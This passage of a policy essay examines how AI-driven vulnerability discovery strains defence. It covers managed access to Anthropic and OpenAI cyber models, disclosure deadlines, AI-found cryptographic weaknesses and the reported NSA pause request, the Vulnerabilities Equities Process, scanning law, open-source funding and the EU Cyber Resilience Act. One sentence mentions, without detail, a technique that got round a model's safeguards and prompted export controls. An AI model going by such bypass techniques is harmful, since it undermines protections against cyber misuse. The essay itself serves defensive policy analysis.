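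The argument that large-scale defence raises attackers' costs applies less well to supply chains. The riskiest firms change from year to year, so the list of points to protect does too. A government that controls a shared supplier, as China does with rare earths, doesn't need to search for a flaw. Stockpiles and alternative suppliers lower *v*, the value of cutting off supplies, instead of raising the cost of finding where to cut.

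Tax law is closer to software. Legislators can close a loophole for everyone at once, without waiting for users to install a fix. But they are often slow, so taxpayers benefit from a loophole for longer and have more reason to search for one. New laws also add loopholes, which taxpayers' advisers can start looking for as soon as each law passes.

Constitutions fit the models worst, because a successful attacker may gain control of the repair process, which brings *μ* close to zero. Unless defenders find and remove weaknesses extremely fast, *m* × *μ* is then also close to zero, and an attack is worthwhile even when it is expensive. Faster recovery can't make up for poor prevention here the way it can at a water utility.

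## Who may search, who is told and who pays for repair

Whether defenders can repair flaws before attackers find them depends partly on policy, including who gets the strongest models first, how long the finder of a flaw keeps it secret, and who has to pay for the repair.

### Giving defenders a head start

Managed access gives vetted defenders a powerful model first so that they can use the adaptation buffer, the period between a dangerous capability's first appearance and its wide spread. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) compares managed access to a lockdown. Covid-19 overwhelmed hospitals because patients arrived faster than staff could treat them, and AI may find flaws faster than developers can test and release patches. Managed access gives developers more time, but they still have to make and distribute the patches, just as people still have to make and distribute a vaccine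 during a lockdown.

Ee and Kraprayoon estimate that models anyone can download trail the best ones by about eight months, which gives defenders a short buffer. Suppose a defender finds a flaw in a hospital device on the first day of that buffer and the manufacturer takes 90 days to write a patch. Hospitals then have about 153 days to install it. According to *Operation Patchlight* (2025), a proposal from the US think tank Institute for Progress, hospitals take an average of 491 days to apply critical security updates. If every unpatched device has the same chance of being patched each day, that average means only about 27% of devices will have the patch when the buffer ends.

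Managed access therefore most helps organisations that already patch quickly, such as browser makers. Slower organisations may not have long to catch up. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

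Ee and Kraprayoon support managed access but accept that it delays useful products, makes developers' claims about their models harder to check, and creates a divide between organisations with and without the model. Glasswing's first partners were mostly large US firms. A small water utility gains little from access, because it has nobody to run the model or act on the results.

They want governments to pay for the missing steps. Help would go first to companies that protect many customers, or to services whose loss would do the most harm. Planners should also consider how long a service takes to recover, since a well-protected grid may be back within hours while a damaged water plant may need days. National laboratories could build "digital twins", detailed simulations of control systems, so that developers can test defensive tools without endangering a working plant. Engineers would then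 work with operators to install the tools. This would help small operators more than a longer head start would.

#### Dependence on American companies

Other countries have a further reason to be wary, because a foreign hospital that relied on a US model could lose it overnight through a decision in Washington. Anthropic launched two new models on 9 June 2026. About three weeks later, Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported their return after US export controls, which were prompted by a technique for getting round one model's safeguards. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the US administration has rejected or pulled back several models, mostly out of public view.

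Wired-Gov's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence* (2026) raises this problem for the UK. *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI*, written by Estonian public bodies, companies and a university, sets out an approach for countries that face more attacks than they can stop. Estonia aims to ensure that no single incident is decisive, rather than to be invulnerable. Backups and manual controls, which no foreign supplier can switch off, serve this aim.

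### How Anthropic and OpenAI decide who gets access

Anthropic sells the same underlying model under two names. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Anthropic's earlier *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that when the arrangement began in June, requests that triggered Fable's safeguards went to a weaker model. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and some of those requests were harmless.

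Since August, defenders have also been able to use Mythos without direct access to it. Claude Security customers submit code and receive only a list of flaws with suggested patches. Anthropic reasons that the greatest risk comes from people who can steer a model through conversation, and that someone who receives only a patch cannot ask for an attack. Other security companies are building Mythos into their own products in the same way.

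Using AI to find weak points is sensible, but a list of flaws is also useful to an attacker. Anthropic says Claude Security scans code that the customer owns. Ownership is hard to establish for open-source software, because anyone can copy it and thousands of organisations may run the same program. An attacker posing as a customer could learn about flaws in other people's systems.

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives defenders different levels of access according to how they qualify. In June, Ee and Kraprayoon described Anthropic as restricting its model to a small group and OpenAI as favouring wider distribution with graduated safeguards. The two companies have since moved closer together. Anthropic now takes applications, while OpenAI said in September that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability and that only trusted testers would get its strongest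 capabilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

In both schemes a company decides who counts as a defender. OpenAI has proposed extending its programme to allied democracies over time. This would reduce the inequality between countries, but OpenAI would still decide who qualifies.

### Does the 90-day deadline still work?

Coordinated disclosure means telling the maker of a flawed product first, and the public only after a patch or a deadline. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, made the usual 90-day deadline widely known from 2014, though no law requires it. Without a deadline, a company could leave a reported flaw unrepaired indefinitely while attackers found it.

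The convention has worked well for large companies. Project Zero reported that in 2021 they took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it found, down from about 80 days three years earlier. If a company meets the deadline, the team now normally waits another 30 days after the patch before publishing details, so that users have time to install it. In 2025 the team began announcing, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which product was affected but not what was wrong. This gives companies that build the product into their own devices early notice that a patch is coming.

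Ninety days is a reasonable deadline for fixing a flaw when reports arrive one at a time. But a volunteer team that can fix two flaws a week and receives 100 reports at once will have fixed only about 26 by the deadline. The finder can then publish the other 74, which helps attackers, or keep quiet, which shows that the deadline isn't enforced. Anthropic has faced this choice with many of its Glasswing reports, which passed their deadlines without a known patch.

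This team needs 50 weeks to make 100 repairs, so sending the reports in small batches wouldn't get the work done any sooner. The order of the repairs matters much more. If 10 of the flaws are serious and the team fixes those first, it finishes them in five weeks. If it fixes all 100 in random order, the average serious flaw waits about 25 weeks.

Overloaded maintainers need longer disclosure deadlines, but AI is also a reason for shorter ones, because the more people search with similar models, the sooner someone else will find the same flaw. Finders could keep a short deadline for the few serious flaws, attach a tested patch to each, and let the minor ones wait until maintainers have time. This depends on reliable severity ratings, and Claude has rated flaws as serious much more often than maintainers have.

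The convention is still workable for most projects. By November, Anthropic had sent each project it contacted between seven and eight reports on average. The convention is failing mainly where reports arrive in large batches or nobody is available to handle them.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

Some flaws can't be repaired within any such deadline. Encryption relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time. If someone finds a faster way to solve one, every program that uses it becomes less safe, even if it was written correctly, and has to switch to a different method. US agencies have until 2035 to finish moving to "post-quantum" methods, which are designed to resist attacks by future quantum computers.

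In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to the statement, the weaknesses don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards and aren't an immediate threat to the public. The companies had told the US government and restricted access to the findings, and they did not publish their methods.

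Two days earlier, the New York Times had reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects US secrets and breaks other countries' codes, had asked the two companies to pause their cryptography research. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) says the agency wanted to limit any further work to a small team that coordinated with it. VandeHei's account also includes Google, to a lesser extent. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. It is unclear whether all of them paused. On 8 December, the NSA objected to the reports and said it wasn't slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The joint statement doesn't mention a request or announce a pause.

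#### Would a pause have helped?

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner, supports caution about publishing a mathematical discovery but opposes slowing the research that leads to it (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). People trust an encryption method because many experts have tried to break it and failed. No one can assume, either, that a discovery will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on that interest.

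The joint statement gives the second point limited support. Two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, but both have leading models, and developers elsewhere may be months behind. US intelligence officials reportedly feared that China would steal the work. A pause would leave less to steal, whereas restricting access keeps the findings only as safe as the companies' own security.

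Some damage from a discovery can't be undone. Adversaries already collect encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later, and changing the encryption does nothing for messages they have stored. A rule from the mathematician Michele Mosca shows who is at risk. Data is exposed when

*x* + *y* > *z*

where *x* is the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* the years needed to change the encryption, and *z* the years until someone can break the old method. Suppose a company's records must stay secret for four years and the change will take three. If an attack is eight years away, the records are safe. If AI brings the attack forward to five years, they are not. A pause that delays the attack by a full year still leaves them exposed, because seven is more than six. Finishing the change in one year instead of three just protects them.

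A pause therefore helps only if organisations use it to change their encryption, and changing faster usually helps more. The companies are moving their own systems in the first half of 2027 instead of several years later. Goldwasser's position seems better overall, as long as developers can keep unpublished findings from being stolen.

#### The cost of telling people only part of it

In July, Anthropic also published attacks on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, according to its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). Flaws cost very little to repair if they are found before a method is in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought there could not be a better time for AI to become good at finding them, because the world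 is still choosing its new cryptographic methods.

The December findings concern methods already in use, which was a good reason to withhold the details, but the partial announcement caused alarm and confusion. On 2 December three US agencies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", without naming them. Speculation followed, including fears that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026). Many people also confused the secret findings with papers on post-quantum methods that Anthropic had published on 30 November.

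Some companies knew more than others. Cloudflare's chief executive wrote that he had been briefed but couldn't share all the details, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026). He advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two older methods that secure most web traffic, could be at risk. Smaller organisations had to judge from such hints how urgent the problem was.

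The NSA's guidance was more useful because the agency told operators what to do. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the NSA listed cryptographic methods to find and remove, and suggested larger versions of established ones, such as 3,072-bit RSA, for systems that can't yet change. It did not say that anyone had broken the listed methods, but an organisation can act on such advice without knowing exactly what the weakness is.

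### When a government wants to keep a flaw

A government that learns of a flaw can tell the maker or keep it secret for spying and attacks. The United States decides through its Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose current rules date from 2017. An agency that finds a flaw submits it to a board of officials from intelligence, defence and civilian departments. The board considers how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much damage they could do with it and how useful it is for intelligence. Members vote if they can't agree, and every year they review the flaws they have kept secret. The government reported disclosing 39 flaws in 2023 but did not say how many it had kept.

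The US government's process for deciding whether to disclose software flaws has exceptions, and the NSA runs its secretariat. The UK has a similar process, led by the intelligence agency GCHQ. Chinese rules from 2021 require companies to report flaws in their products to a ministry within 48 hours, which could let the state learn of the flaws before a patch exists.

The best-known failure involved a flaw in Microsoft Windows that the NSA reportedly kept secret for more than five years. After thieves stole the agency's tool for exploiting it, Microsoft released a patch in March 2017. The thieves published the tool in April, and in May the WannaCry attack used it to disable computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. The NSA's decision to keep the flaw secret made the attack possible, but slow installation of the patch was also to blame.

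AI weakens the case for governments keeping software flaws secret. RAND research cited by Wired-Gov found that zero-day attack tools stayed useful for an average of 6.9 years. RAND also estimated that outsiders find about 5.7% of a stock of zero-day flaws each year. At that rate, the chance that somebody else finds a given flaw within 6.9 years is about 33%. If widespread AI searching raised the yearly rate to 30%, the chance would be 91%. A government that kept the flaw secret would then be leaving its own hospitals and companies exposed for an advantage that would probably not last.

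The NSA has a conflict of interest over the December findings, since it could use them against other countries. But it has urged operators to replace their encryption sooner, which has made any secret attack on the old methods less valuable.

### Keeping maps of weak points secret

An attacker could use a list of a country's fragile points to choose targets. In 2014 the Wall Street Journal reported on a confidential government study which found that losing a small number of substations could black out much of the United States. The newspaper did not name the substations. Congress strengthened protection for such information the following year. The federal energy regulator can now keep detailed engineering information about the grid out of public records and share it with people who show a need for it and sign an agreement.

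A wider US scheme, Protected Critical Infrastructure Information, dates from 2002. A company that volunteers details of its weaknesses can have those details shielded from public records requests. Regulators can't use the protected material to punish the company, and nobody can use it in a civil lawsuit without the company's consent. These protections address a recurring problem in mapping power grids and supply chains, where owners won't share data that might embarrass them or help an attacker.

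Keeping weaknesses secret makes neglect easier to hide. If a utility reports a failing transformer and then does nothing for seven years, residents may never find out. A reasonable compromise is to keep the location of each open weakness secret but publish how many there are, how long they have been open and how many the owners have repaired. An independent auditor with access to the full list could check the figures.

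Secrecy will also offer less protection as AI improves. A model that can piece together a supply chain from customs papers and company reports can map a power grid in much the same way from planning applications and aerial photographs, though each document may be harmless by itself. Governments could search public records this way to see what an outsider can learn, but they can't recall copies people have already made.

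Owners can sometimes find a shared weakness without anyone building a central map. Suppose two manufacturers want to know whether they have a supplier in common. Each converts its suppliers' names into numbers by the same public method, then scrambles them with a secret key. They exchange the lists, and each scrambles the other's with its own key. With a suitable type of scrambling, the order of the two keys makes no difference, so

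scramble_B(scramble_A(name)) = scramble_A(scramble_B(name))

A supplier on both lists therefore produces the same final number, while the other names stay hidden. But a dishonest company could add suppliers it doesn't use to find out whether its rival uses them. The method also requires both companies to spell names the same way, and misspellings are common in trade records.

### Scanning systems that belong to someone else

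AI could search every device connected to the internet for known flaws, but whoever runs the search will not own most of those devices. Reading information that a device sends to anyone who connects, such as its software version, generally carries the least legal risk. Trying a password or triggering a flaw without the owner's permission is a crime in most countries. Requiring permission protects equipment as well as privacy, because even a gentle scan can crash an old industrial controller.

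US federal law prohibits accessing a computer "without authorization". Since 2022 the Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but this policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing. Belgium has gone further with a law that took effect in 2023, which lets people look for flaws in Belgian organisations' systems without prior permission. They must do no more than necessary, promptly tell the owner and the national cybersecurity centre, and not publish without the centre's consent.

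The Belgian rule suits a person who tests one system with care. A program that tests a million systems could cause many failures before anyone noticed a mistake, and could send small organisations more reports than they can handle. A public agency that scans only for information that devices make public would avoid most of that risk. The US cybersecurity agency CISA already does this free for organisations that sign up. It can also require internet providers to identify the owner of a vulnerable device connected to critical infrastructure, because a scan reveals a network address but often not whom to warn.

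### Why nobody pays for open-source security

Everyone who uses open-source software benefits from a repair whether or not they contributed to it, so each user expects someone else to look for flaws. The manufacturers that shared a chemical plant had the same problem, but open-source software has far more users, and they usually have no contract with the maintainers. According to IFP, one assessment found that 70% of the code in commercial use came from open-source libraries. One criminal may make millions from an attack, while the gains from preventing it are spread among all the users.

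*Operation Patchlight*, which the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed in August 2025, called for spending $2.4 billion over three years in two parts. "Fix" would spend $1.4 billion on finding and repairing flaws in open-source code, with annual spending rising from $100 million in 2025 to $1 billion in 2027. "Empower" would give $1 billion to developers of AI tools for people who run critical infrastructure. For example, an AI assistant at a hospital could warn staff about a new patch and suggest changes to any software that conflicted with it. AI companies would also provide at least $1 billion worth of free or discounted services a year for five years. The money could come from government, charities and industry.

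Companies have since provided some of this. Anthropic gave Glasswing's partners early access and credits, much as the plan recommended. Public money seems to have been slower to arrive. In June 2026, ten months after Brundage's proposal, Ee and Kraprayoon were still calling for a similar government-backed programme. They mention a smaller example, in which a US health research agency invested more than $40 million in automatic patching for hospitals.

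Brundage's central warning, that AI would only lengthen the list of unrepaired flaws unless somebody also paid for patching, has held up well. A government that adopted the plan now could spend less of the first $1.4 billion on searching, which has become cheap, and more on the people who check and release patches. Brundage included labour costs, which the credits that companies have offered don't cover.

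### What the EU Cyber Resilience Act requires

The European Union places most of the burden on sellers. Its 2024 Cyber Resilience Act covers nearly all software and connected devices sold in the EU. Under the Act's timetable, the rules for reporting flaws came first, and since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to report any that attackers are actively exploiting.

| Report | Deadline |
|---|---|
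| Early warning | 24 hours after the manufacturer learns of the exploitation |
| Fuller notification | 72 hours after the manufacturer learns of it |
| Final report | 14 days after a patch or other remedy is available |

The reports go to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency. No report is required for a flaw that AI has found but nobody has exploited, so most of the thousands of findings from projects like Glasswing fall outside the rule. Security experts warned in 2023, while lawmakers were still debating the Act, that a central collection of unpatched flaws would attract spies. The final version lets a response team delay passing on a report for security reasons, which reduces the danger but doesn't remove it.

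Most other duties begin on 11 December 2027. From then on, manufacturers may not sell products with known exploitable flaws, and they must provide free security updates for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. Fines for the most serious violations can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act largely exempts volunteers who don't sell their software, and it requires manufacturers to help them. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in an open-source component must report it to the maintainer, repair it in its own product and share any fix it has written. Companies that have long used such code for free will have to do some of the work of maintaining it. Maintainers will still have to review what they receive, and many manufacturers may each send a different fix for the same flaw.

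Cheap AI scans make the ban on known flaws stricter than its drafters probably expected. A manufacturer that scans its product may find hundreds of flaws it then has to deal with, but it could avoid that work by not looking and saying it knew of none. The Act tries to prevent this by also requiring regular testing. Regulators will need to decide how thorough that testing has to be. A scan that costs a few thousand dollars is a reasonable minimum for a widely used device.

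The Act does less for old equipment. The reporting duty covers products already on sale, but most of the other requirements apply only to products sold or substantially changed after December 2027. Many water utilities will be running older controllers for decades.

### Subsidy, liability and mandates

Governments can pay for repairs, make someone liable for the harm that flaws cause, or require a minimum standard. Each approach works for only some owners.

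| Who has to make the repair | Subsidy | Liability | Mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer maintainer | Pays for time to review patches | May persuade the volunteer to quit | May do the same |
| Company that sells devices | Pays for work the company should do anyway | Gives it a reason to prevent harm | Sets a minimum for all its competitors |
| Small utility | Pays for staff and new equipment | Can exceed what the utility can pay | Needs money to go with it |
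| Owner of a device whose maker has closed | Can pay for a replacement | Leaves no maker to sue | Leaves no maker to regulate |

Subsidy is the only approach that reaches all four, but it depends on continued political support. In April 2025 the US government came within a day of letting funding lapse for the public catalogue of software flaws that defenders worldwide rely on. Subsidies can also reward neglect if a company that underspent on security gets the same help as one that didn't. Governments can limit this by paying for shared work, such as reviewing patches for a software library that thousands of companies use.

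Liability lets companies choose the cheapest way to prevent harm, and officials don't have to foresee every flaw. It works poorly when the penalty is small compared with the damage or arrives years later. After its 2017 data breach, Equifax agreed to pay up to $700 million, less than $5 for each person whose records the attackers took. Victims also struggle to prove which of several flaws caused their loss. Under a new EU directive, people can claim compensation for harm from defective software, including missing security updates, if the product went on sale after 9 December 2026. The directive covers injury and damage to private property, so a utility can't use it to recover lost income. It also excludes open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

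Mandates apply before harm occurs and stop careless companies from undercutting careful ones. They work badly when those who must comply can't afford to. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency told states to include cybersecurity in their inspections of water systems. Three states sued, and water industry groups joined them, arguing that the agency had exceeded its powers and that small utilities would bear the cost. The agency withdrew the rule within eight months. A fixed deadline for patches can also do harm if it leads an operator to install an untested update on a working pump.

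The EU's division is a sensible start, since companies that sell products can include the cost of repair in the price, while volunteers cannot. But small utilities must still pay to replace equipment that is too old for the new rules to cover. A government that requires them to replace or disconnect it will have to provide much of the money or let them charge more for water.
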